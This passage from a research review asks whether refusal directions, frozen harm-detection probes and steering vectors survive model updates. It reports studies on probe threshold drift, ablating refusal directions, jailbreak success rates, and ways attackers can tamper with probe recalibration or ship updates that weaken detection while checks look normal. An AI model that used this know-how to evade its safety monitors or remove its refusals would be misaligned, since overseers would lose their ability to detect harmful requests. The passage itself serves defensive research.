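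The researchers then tested both rebuilt directions in the chat model. Ablating the one built from the chat model's active features cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as ablating the real refusal direction. Ablating the other left about 70% of responses safe. Adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless prompts about half the time, while adding the second did so less than 5% of the time.

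So features that exist before any safety training can control refusal, once chat training has made them respond to harmful prompts. But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the real direction's squared length. The rest may come from features that the selection missed or that chat training created. The causal test also covers only one small model and the change from base to chat, in which refusal appears. No comparable test shows whether a customer's fine-tuning of the chat model removes refusal by leaving these features intact but no longer active on harmful prompts.

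## Detectors kept unchanged after the model is updated

The angle between an old and a new direction does not show whether an old detector still works, so in 2026 several researchers tested this directly by training probes on one model, freezing them and running them on updated versions of it. Their results seem to conflict at first. Duan found that fine-tuning often damages frozen probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos found almost no loss in performance after much heavier training. Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found probes that ranked prompts about as well as before but in one case flagged 15 times as many harmless ones.

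### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four tasks. The harmfulness probe used prompts labelled harmful or harmless in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The privacy probe was trained to detect personal information, and the high-stakes probe to distinguish serious situations from minor ones in matched artificial examples. The "refusal-compliance" probe used XSTest, whose safe questions sound like its unsafe ones. Its labels record whether each question is safe, not whether the model refused it, so despite its name the probe is a harm detector trained on difficult examples.

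Each probe used the activation at the last token of the formatted prompt, taken from one of six layers, and Duan trained each probe five times on different subsets of the examples. The twelve updates were five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and a QLoRA adapter. The LoRA adapters were trained on general instructions, refusals or removing personal information from text. Three of the quantised models existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and training subset.

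| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more (%) | Ended below 0.70 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Quantisation, GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| LoRA folded into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

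Across all the quantised models, only 1.9% of cells lost 0.05 or more. Folding an adapter into the weights instead of keeping it separate made almost no difference. Of 720 matched cells, 3 had a loss that large in one version but not the other, so the damage comes from the change in weights and not from the way the software applies it.

The detectors performed worst after QLoRA training. However, Duan trained the QLoRA adapter only on safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data. The harmfulness probe degraded mainly after safety training, so some of the gap between QLoRA and LoRA may come from the data rather than the quantised base.

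Results varied as much between tasks as between updates. The detection column in the next table shows the median change, in percentage points, in the share of positive examples caught when the threshold allows 1% false positives.

| Probe | Original AUROC | Median change in AUROC | Change in detection | Fell by 0.05 or more (%) | Ended below 0.70 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 | 7.9 | 0 |
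| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 | 21.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 | 35.9 | 4.3 |
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 | 57.1 | 28.4 |

The privacy probe started with the lowest AUROC, so a smaller loss was enough to make it unusable. Some of the updates also directly retrained how the models handle personal information. The harmfulness probe had a median AUROC loss of only 0.024, but its detection rate fell by 10 points. The 10-point figure is imprecise because detection was measured at a 1% false-positive rate, which depends on one or two of the roughly 150 harmless prompts in the test set.

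There is less evidence about fine-tuning than the number of cells suggests, because all the fine-tuned cells come from two models and eight trained adapters, and probes at neighbouring layers of the same model tend to fail together. The percentages describe these adapters well, but another developer's adapter could weaken probes much more or much less. In a smaller test, probes that read the model's answer lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. The larger loss matters for systems such as Anthropic's, whose probes also read the answer.

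Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. Checking the 30% of cells that this predictor ranked as most at risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than simpler rankings did. A developer can use the predictions to decide which probes to test first, but not as a substitute for testing.

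### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos studied heavier updates. He trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger model R1 by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 R1 examples. The probes used the average activation over the last eight tokens of the prompt. The prompts had no chat template, so the base model and its successors processed identical text.

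The training prompts came from XSTest. To keep a probe from relying on particular words, Tsatsos always tested it on types of question that were not in its training data. He also tested it on OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The table shows how far the difference-in-means direction rotated and how much AUROC changed when he applied the old probe to the updated model.

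| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Change on XSTest | Change on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| | Chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| | Chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| | Chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
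| | Chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

On XSTest, AUROC fell only after the three largest rotations, and by no more than 0.011. On OR-Bench, however, it rose by 0.042 for the distilled Llama model, which had the largest rotation. Tsatsos saw no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC, and several probes did better on the new model than on the old one. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so small losses could have gone undetected. For the distilled Llama model, the margin of error allows for a loss as large as 0.034, and Tsatsos warns that the true margin is wider.

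It may seem that a direction that has turned by an angle θ should lose a fixed share of its power to separate the two classes. This is true in a simple case. Suppose the harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds of the same size, and let d' be the distance between their centres divided by their spread. If the scores follow normal distributions, then

AUROC = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Reading the clouds along a direction θ away from the best one shrinks d' to d'·cos θ. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d' of 2.09. Turning the probe by 35.1° would reduce that to 1.71 and the AUROC to 0.886. The old probe actually scored 0.897.

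So even the full drop in cosine similarity would have lowered AUROC by less than 0.05. The successors also separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than their base models did. New probes trained on the successors scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probes had on the base models. An old probe therefore captured less of the available separation, but there was more separation to capture.

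Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so an old probe can lose less separation than the cosine suggests. Suppose an update changes the gap between the class averages from (4, 0) to (4, 3), a turn of 37° with a cosine of 0.8. If both classes have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second, and the two coordinates vary independently, the extra 3 barely helps to tell the classes apart. The best possible d' is √(4² + 0.3²), or 4.01, and an old probe that uses only the first coordinate still has a d' of 4. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation available to new ones, compared with the 82 to 86% predicted from the cosines. In the chat models, the share kept did not differ consistently from the cosine.

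Tsatsos built 38 other directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a question begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The rotation is therefore not specific to safety, and a large angle may show only that training has changed the model a great deal.

These results differ sharply from those in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a 2026 workshop paper that simulated drift by perturbing the embeddings that a safety classifier reads. A perturbation equivalent to about 1° cut AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that distillation had moved individual prompts' activations by an average of 16° to 38°, depending on the model, yet the old probes still worked. Artificial noise is evidently a poor approximation of how training changes a model.

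A probe that still works after an update also keeps its earlier weaknesses. On XSTest, the probes clearly outperformed the best text-only classifier, which learned from sequences of three to five characters. On OR-Bench, the base models' probes had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for that classifier, and the advantage for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic requests, but also 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. On the distilled models, they flagged 38 to 68% of these harmless requests.

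This weakness may explain some of the probes' stability. An update does not change the words in a prompt, and every version of a model has to represent them. A probe that relies on alarming words could therefore transfer well without detecting harm in either version.

### Good ranking, wrong threshold

Shire and Kim studied what happens to a detector's threshold when the model is updated. They trained linear probes on 3,200 prompts, using the average activation over each prompt's tokens at the layer that worked best in the original model. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to 16 public updates. They paired two of the updates with a second dataset as well, giving 18 comparisons.

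AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one other. When Mistral-7B v0.1 became a chat model, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table shows seven of the comparisons. The first four use the Aegis 2.0 dataset and the other three use WildGuardMix, so detection rates can be compared only within each group.

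| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after (%) | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6, 79.1 | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3, 68.1 | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0, 57.0 | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1, 42.7 | 0.909, 0.913 |
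| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0, 89.8 | 0.973, 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.1 | 82.9, 83.7 | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8, 36.5 | 0.978, 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over 1,000 ways of dividing the harmless prompts, so the first is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

An update can raise a detector's false positive rate without changing its AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 above the new mean and flags 3.4%. If the update raises every score by 1, the threshold flags 9.2%. AUROC does not change in either case, because the harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount.

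The same rise pushes more harmful prompts over the threshold. Detection improved in all ten comparisons where false positives at least doubled, so a developer who tested only on attacks would have thought the update had helped. The second Mistral update instead halved the number of harmful prompts above the threshold, and AUROC again barely changed.

A rise of 0.5 multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the threshold is stricter. With a target of 1%, the rate rises to 3.4 times the target. With a target of 5%, where the threshold is 1.64, it rises to about 12.6%, which is 2.5 times the target but adds more false alarms in total. In Shire and Kim's data, the rate at least doubled in ten comparisons with a 1% target and in five with a 5% target.

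Updates can also widen the scores. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2, the threshold of 2.33 flags 2.6%. Shire and Kim therefore modelled each harmless prompt's new score from its old one with

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation and μ₁ and σ₁ the new ones. In 63 comparisons at various layers, the model reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. A version that allowed only a shift managed 73.0%. The model explains the change but does not forecast it, because it needs scores from the updated model.

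Fine-tuning on safety data raised the detector's false-positive rate more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgements about safety. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times the target with Alpaca and 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF. Longer training did not raise the rate further. Each result comes from a single training run. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side of the probe associated with harm. If they are right, improving a model's refusals could make its detector raise more false alarms.

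### Why the results differ

The type of update accounts for part of the disagreement. Quantisation barely lowered AUROC in Duan's tests, but Duan did not report the false-positive rate at the old threshold. A shift in all the scores would change that rate, and other kinds of compression can cause such a shift. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission which found that a frozen harm probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold after pruning that set two of every four weights to zero.

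The first round of training on a base model seems to matter more than later rounds. Shire and Kim describe two other relevant anonymous submissions, which became public in October 2026. *Fighting the Drift* followed frozen probes through supervised, preference and reinforcement learning in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen probes and refitted ones appeared after the supervised stage. *The Base Case* found that updating an already trained chat model moved a 5% threshold less than updating a base model did, but that the ranking of prompts survived in both cases.

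*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fits this pattern, though it trained a different kind of probe, one that detects whether OLMo models represent a prompt as a test. The probe directions from the supervised, preference-trained and reasoning versions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 and 0.83 with the base model's direction in the two model sizes tested. Tsatsos also found that activations in a few models that had undergone only reinforcement learning were almost identical to the base models'. However, Duan's results with adapters show that training a finished chat model on new data can still do damage.

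The choice of prompts explains another part of the disagreement, but only part. Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, as Tsatsos's did, and its median loss was only 0.005, so the two studies largely agree on those prompts. But results also differ between studies that used the same dataset. Duan's harmfulness probe and many of Shire and Kim's probes used WildGuardMix, with quite different results, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports drops of up to 10 points for Qwen2.5 on XSTest.

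The studies also read different parts of the model:

| Study | Tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Duan | Last token of the formatted prompt | Six fixed layers |
| Tsatsos | Average of the last eight tokens, no template | Best layer in the base model |
| Shire and Kim | Average over the prompt's tokens | Best layer in the original model |

Averages that include poor layers exaggerate the practical damage, because a developer would normally use the best layer. Shire and Kim found AUROC losses of up to 0.106 at other layers, but the largest loss was below 0.05 in most of their models.

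The token position may matter more. Cao and colleagues' frozen probes worked better at the end of the request than at the end of the template. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar difference in a task about who had written a text, which was unrelated to harm. Probes from base models transferred to the final models with little loss at the text's own tokens, and more of the change occurred at the positions after the text. Duan used the position where one would expect the most change.

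The position at which activations are read can even determine whether an update raises or lowers the false-positive rate. With activations averaged over the prompt, the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more than doubled the rate. When Shire and Kim instead read the last token of the template and chose the layer again, the update cut the rate by more than half. The newer model's template also adds a default system message, which complicates this case. A developer who changes the template along with the weights has to treat both as part of the update.

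These results don't identify the exact cause. Shire and Kim's adapters lowered their probes' AUROC by a median of 0.009, about a quarter of the drop Duan found with LoRA, but Shire and Kim say they cannot separate the effects of model, data, task and amount of training. The studies agree that AUROC alone is an inadequate check. Across all layers tested in Shire and Kim's first set of updates, a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria found only 1.9% of the thresholds whose false-positive rate, originally set at 1%, had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts crossed the old threshold before and after the update found 93.6% of these thresholds and correctly passed 88.6% of the rest.

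A detector can also keep working after the model has mostly stopped refusing. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, the model DarkIdol-1.2-Uncensored kept its safety direction and a wide separation between harmful and harmless prompts, yet it complied 97% of the time. A developer therefore has to test refusals separately after an update.

### Repairing a detector

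| Method | What the developer needs | What it restores or preserves | What can remain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Stored harmless prompts | The false-positive rate | Any loss of ranking |
| Map new activations to old ones | Unlabelled prompts, run through both models | AUROC | The false-positive rate |
| Use similarities to anchor prompts | A probe designed this way from the start | Much of the AUROC | Uneven results across models and tasks |
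| Refit the probe | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts | Nearly all the AUROC | Faults in the training data |

**Resetting the threshold** takes the least work. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 stored prompts, Shire and Kim brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. Detection then depends on how well the old probe separates harmful from harmless prompts in the new model. After the reset, probes caught 35 to 72% of harmful prompts. For the first Mistral update, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0, down from 39.6% before the update.

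The stored prompts have to resemble those used to set the original threshold. *The Base Case* found that resetting on harmless prompts from another source left the false-positive rate off target. There also have to be enough stored prompts. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reset thresholds with 100 harmless prompts after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a small number of examples. The target false-positive rate was 5%, but the rates on new harmless prompts were 4% to 9%. With 100 prompts, a 5% threshold depends on about five scores, so errors of a few percentage points are unsurprising. Resetting the threshold also couldn't improve how the probes ranked prompts, which AUROC measures. The frozen probes' AUROC in that study was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a classifier that used only the words.

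A related repair recalculates the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to standardise activations. This goes wrong if the proportion of harmful prompts differs from that in the training set. Suppose harmful activations average 4 and harmless ones 0 along the probe's direction. In a training set with equal numbers of each, the mean is 2, so a typical harmless prompt scores −2 after centring. If the developer recalculates the mean on traffic that is 99% harmless, it falls to 0.04, and the same prompt scores −0.04. Every score rises by almost 2. Shire and Kim found that recalculating on such traffic gave 5 to 24 times the intended number of false positives and was usually worse than doing nothing. Recalculating on a balanced set of prompts gave 1.0 to 1.7 times the intended number.

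**Mapping activations** deals with lost ranking. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and finds a matrix A for which

A · h_new ≈ h_old

The old probe then scores the mapped activation, A·h_new. Duan tried this on 216 cells and repaired all 111 that needed it. The criterion was lenient, as a repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or raise AUROC above 0.70, but the results were much better than that. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, and mapping brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Performance got worse when Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of activations, so the repair depends on matching the two models prompt by prompt.

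Mapping does not reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map to 27 updates, in three groups of nine. A general linear map left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all 27 cases, and a map restricted to rotations and reflections did so in 13. Their frozen probes had lost little AUROC before mapping, so these tests don't show how well mapping recovers it. *Fighting the Drift* examined probes that had become worse at ranking. It found that mapping closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but sometimes the mapped probe still fell short of the refitted one, or mapping made the frozen probe worse. A developer who maps activations should still measure the false-positive rate and reset the threshold if necessary.

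**Anchored probes** aim to avoid the problem in advance. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos describe each prompt by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed list of anchor prompts. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x), then compute its angle to the corresponding vector of each anchor a:

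angle = arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (|g(x)| |g(a)|) )

With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles instead of the activations. If an update rotated every activation in the same way, the angles would stay the same, and so would the probe's output. The method can also move a probe between models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, because the list of angles always has the same length. But adding the same vector to every activation changes the angles, so anchors don't remove the kind of shift that moves a threshold.

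Anchored probes lost less AUROC than ordinary ones after quantisation, LoRA and QLoRA. Before these changes, their AUROC was only slightly lower. On BeaverTails, where probes predicted whether the model's answer was unsafe, it was 0.949, compared with 0.965 for ordinary probes. Anchored probes were much less dependable when moved to a different model. Their AUROC averaged 0.864 within the group of models that Bakker and Louizos used for development, but fell to between 0.575 and 0.792 on three outside models. These estimates are imprecise because the three models rarely gave unsafe answers. The detection rate at a 10% false-positive rate fell further than AUROC did.

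It is also hard to predict where a transferred probe will work. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between models using unlabelled neutral text and found that a closer match between the models' activations did not mean better detection. Performance declined on long prompts with hidden instructions and on attacks adapted to evade the probe.

**Refitting** the probe on labelled prompts is the most thorough repair. In 42 cells that Duan examined, it recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so the activations still contained the information, but the old probe's direction was wrong. Refitting gains little when the old probe still ranks prompts about as well as before the update. It changed AUROC by a median of 0.002 in Shire and Kim's models, and new probes in Tsatsos's successor models beat the transferred ones by 0.006 to 0.033.

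Refitting a probe can also reduce its errors if the updated model represents the property more clearly. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to recognise true statements in OLMo-3 and found fewer errors in the post-trained versions than in the base model, regardless of the number of labelled examples. But if the old probe relied on the wording of its training prompts, a new one fitted to the same prompts will too, and it will also need a new threshold.

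### When someone tampers with the repair

A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 stored harmless prompts depends on only the ten highest scores, so anyone who can alter a few of those prompts can shift it substantially. Shire and Kim tested an attacker who knows the probe and replaces some of the stored harmless prompts with harmful ones. Five to ten replacements cut detection by at least 10 percentage points. With ten, the detector flagged only 0.6 to 1.7% of harmful prompts after its threshold was reset. Mapping activations was much more resistant. The same kind of tampering with up to 1% of the prompts changed the mapped probe's false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 tests.

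If a developer sets the threshold from live traffic instead of a stored set of prompts, anyone who can send prompts can shift it. Shire and Kim tried keeping the threshold at the same rank among recent scores. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5% after the update, the probe caught only 21 to 32% of harmful prompts, because the extra attacks had raised the threshold. A fixed set of harmless prompts is safer because outsiders cannot change it.

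A protected set is not enough if an attacker produced the update, as could happen with a fine-tuned model from an untrusted supplier. In Shire and Kim's tests, such an attacker reduced detection for one of three targeted categories of harm in three out of five attempts, while overall AUROC and the estimated false-positive rate looked normal. Testing on a small, secret set of labelled harmful prompts covering all three categories revealed the drop in every one of these cases. Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack, and did not test it against an attacker who knew which prompts it used.

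## Steering vectors reused after fine-tuning or compression

Steering with a vector from the original model depends on how the later layers respond to it, and fine-tuning or compression may have changed those layers. The vector can therefore fail in the changed model even when a probe from the original model still works there. It can also still work when the changed model's own refusal direction is different.

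### Between pretrained and chat models

Chat training changes a pretrained model a great deal, so it is a fairly demanding test of whether a steering vector still works after fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues took vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, from the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B and added them to the chat version. The vectors steered the chat model, most strongly at layers 10 to 15. The similarity between the two models' vectors generally fell with depth, but it peaked again between layers 7 and 15.

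Another of their experiments shows how fine-tuning can change a vector's effect. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to choose refusing answers to multiple-choice questions, which raised its refusal score on open-ended questions from 4.62 to 5.34 out of 10. Adding a refusal vector to the trained model then lowered the score to 4.42. In the original chat model, steering at the same strength had left the score at 4.62. The corrigibility vector had the intended effect, raising the corrigibility score from 6.49 to 7.28 in a model already trained to be corrigible.

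Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, moved vectors from chat models to pretrained ones. They used Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, each paired with its chat version (Vicuna 7B for LLaMA 1). They computed each vector from 32 pairs of instructions and tested it on 100 harmful requests. The pretrained models already refused 48% of these requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models.

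Adding the chat model's vector raised refusal rates above 88% in pretrained Qwen and Gemma, and it also induced refusals in LLaMA 1. Ablating the refusal direction stopped pretrained Qwen and Gemma from refusing, but it did not work in LLaMA 1. Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT, while the data for the other two may contain ChatGPT's refusals, so those models could have learned chat-style refusal before any chat training. They also suggest that LLaMA 1 may be less capable, or that newer pretraining methods may explain the difference. Three models are too few to settle the question.

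### Why adding a vector can work where removing it fails

Suppose whether the later layers produce a refusal depends on an activation's projection onto a unit vector r, and the transferred direction d is a unit vector whose cosine with r is c. Adding a·d raises the projection onto r by a·c. If c is 0.5, the defender can double a to get the same increase as adding a·r.

Ablation has no strength to turn up. If a harmful prompt's activation is m·r, removing its component along d leaves a projection onto r of

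m(1 − c²)

With c = 0.5, 75% of the refusal signal survives. Even with c = 0.9, 19% survives, which may be enough for the model to refuse.

A model may also have several mechanisms for refusal, in which case an added vector needs to activate only one of them, but ablation has to block them all. Kissane and colleagues suggest that refusal in LLaMA 1 may not depend on a single direction. In Vicuna, ablating the model's own direction worked but ablating LLaMA 1's direction did not, which is clearer evidence of a mismatch between the two models.

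A defender only needs to add the vector, and addition is the operation that transfers. But when Kissane and colleagues added the vector to the pretrained models, the models also refused harmless requests from Alpaca. This shows that an old vector can still cause refusal in a changed model, but not whether the old strength, or the old rule for when to steer, still suits that model. The kind of refusal can also change. LLaMA 1's own vector often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it does not understand the request or cannot carry it out.

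### Quantised and pruned models

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compressed Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in several ways and searched for the refusal direction again in each result. LLM.int8() and AWQ quantise the weights. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, while Wanda also considers how large each weight's input usually is. Wanda's score for a weight is

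|weight| × size of its input over a set of calibration prompts

Chhabra and Khalili removed half of the weights. They ran Wanda once calibrating on everyday instructions from Alpaca and once on harmful requests and refusals. The last column of the table gives the success rate of precomputed adversarial suffixes in the original and the compressed model. Chhabra and Khalili did not report this rate for the quantised models.

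| Model | Compression | Same layer and token as before | Cosine with original direction | Suffix ASR, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | LLM.int8() | Yes | 0.996 | – |
| | AWQ | Yes | 0.996 | – |
| | Wanda, safety data | No | 0.351 | 9, 13 |
| | Wanda, Alpaca | No | 0.539 | 9, 24 |
| | Magnitude pruning | No | 0.337 | 9, 35 |
| Llama 3 8B | LLM.int8() | Yes | 0.990 | – |
| | AWQ | Yes | 0.994 | – |
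| | Wanda, safety data | No | 0.732 | 1, 4 |
| | Wanda, Alpaca | Yes | 0.902 | 1, 13 |

Quantisation hardly changed the direction. The low cosines after pruning may overstate how far the direction moved, because most of them compare directions from different layers or token positions, which would differ somewhat even within one unchanged model. Only the last row compares directions from the same layer and token position before and after pruning, and its cosine is 0.902.

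Chhabra and Khalili conclude that changes in the refusal direction accompany a loss of safety and explain why quantised models are safer than pruned ones. Their figures fit this loosely at best. The pruned Llama 3 whose direction changed least lost more safety than the one whose direction had a cosine similarity of 0.732 with the original. Llama 2 pruned with safety data had a cosine similarity of only 0.351, yet its compliance with plain harmful requests rose only from 16% to 17%.

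They then wrote the original model's direction r into one layer of each pruned model with the amplifying edit W + α·rrᵀW. This reduced most of the attack success rates, some to below their original levels. For Llama 2 pruned with safety data, the reported 41% relative reduction lowers compliance with plain harmful requests from 17% to about 10%, compared with 16% before pruning. Other rates stayed well above the original. For Llama 2 pruned with Alpaca, suffix attack success fell from 24% to about 14%, compared with 9% before pruning. After magnitude pruning, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 60% to 48%, still three times the original 16%. Some of the Llama 3 results cannot be right as printed, since they include an 18.4% reduction in a rate of one prompt in 100. The edit also fills in weights that pruning had set to zero, which slightly reduces the compression. Accuracy on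 five general benchmarks changed by 2 points at most, but the study did not measure over-refusal.

No one in this study added the original vector to a running quantised model. A direction with a cosine of 0.99 at the same layer and token would very probably still work, and a developer could check this with a few dozen prompts.

Compressed models can also help to find a vector for the uncompressed one. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied models that call software tools, which sometimes refuse in words while proposing the harmful call anyway. A well-trained model does this too rarely to provide many examples. Bonás and colleagues therefore also ran a 4-bit copy on the same requests, recorded the share z of its answers to each request that contained a harmful call, and used those shares to weight the 16-bit model's activations h:

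d ∝ average of (z − mean z)·h

If the mean share is 0.25, a request with a share of 0.5 gets a weight of +0.25 and one with a share of 0 gets −0.25. The direction therefore points toward harmful calls, so the defender subtracts it. A direction built this way from requests in five languages, none of them Arabic, cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful calls on Arabic requests by 22 percentage points.

### Putting the original model's refusal direction into a fine-tuned model

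Chhabra, Khalili and three colleagues later developed SPECTRA, a method for repairing models whose refusals had weakened after fine-tuning on medical, legal or financial data. They describe it in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. The refusal direction comes from what the paper calls the "base model", meaning the safety-trained chat model before the domain fine-tuning, not a pretrained model.

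SPECTRA uses the same edit as the work on pruning, with one restriction. The researchers run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model, collect the outputs of the matrix W that they plan to edit, and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which those outputs are largest. With these directions as the columns of U, and r₁ as the original model's refusal direction, the edit is

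W' = W + α·r₁r₁ᵀΠW, where Π = UUᵀ

An output h then becomes

h' = h + α(r₁·Πh)r₁

For example, let r₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that harmful prompts mostly use the horizontal axis, so Π keeps only the first coordinate. An output of (4, 2) receives a push of 0.6 × 4 × α = 2.4α. An output of (0, 2) receives no push, but without Π it would receive 0.8 × 2 × α = 1.6α.

The restriction is looser than this example suggests. In the Llama 2 models, Π kept 2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096 dimensions. The researchers also chose those dimensions using only harmful prompts, so the dimensions include anything that harmful and harmless prompts have in common.

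To choose a direction and where to use it, they tried several combinations on a medical version of Llama 2 7B, leaving out Π. GCG succeeded against the unedited medical model 31% of the time. The table shows its success rate, in percent, after each edit.

| Direction written into the weights | At the tuned model's refusal layer | At the original model's refusal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's | 4 | 20 |
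| Tuned model's own | 25 | 27 |
| Difference between the two | 4 | 18 |

Fine-tuning had moved refusal from layer 14 to layer 13. The original direction worked much better than the fine-tuned model's direction, provided that it was applied at layer 13. The researchers attribute the advantage to selectivity. At the last token of the prompt, an edit with the original direction responded far more to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, while an edit with the fine-tuned model's direction responded almost equally to both.

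But the original direction came from the last token and the tuned model's from the fifth-to-last, so the comparison changes both the model and the token. A direction from the tuned model's own last token might have worked as well. The difference vector also worked, which suggests that more than one direction would, although with that edit the model complied with 3% of plain harmful requests, compared with none for the original direction.

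After fine-tuning, the edited layer wrote about a quarter less along each direction than the same layer in the original chat model. Almost all of this loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers, not from changes to the layer's own weights. The edit amplified the signal that remained.

The next table shows ASR in percent before and after the full method. GPTFuzz mutates human-written jailbreaks, and TAP uses another language model to refine its prompts. The domain column covers harmful requests from the model's own field.

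| Model | Tuned on | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Domain requests | Change in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Medicine | 31, 6 | 8.8, 0 | 22, 0 | 28.8, 11.6 | +0.2 |
| | Law | 66, 43 | 15, 13 | 58, 0 | 17.0, 6.5 | −0.8 |
| | Finance | 62, 47 | 7.8, 7.8 | 28, 0 | 8.5, 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Medicine | 36, 0 | 68.6, 7.0 | 36, 0 | 20.0, 5.4 | +0.3 |
| | Finance | 66, 1 | 64.7, 0 | 8, 10 | 71.8, 7.0 | +1.3 |

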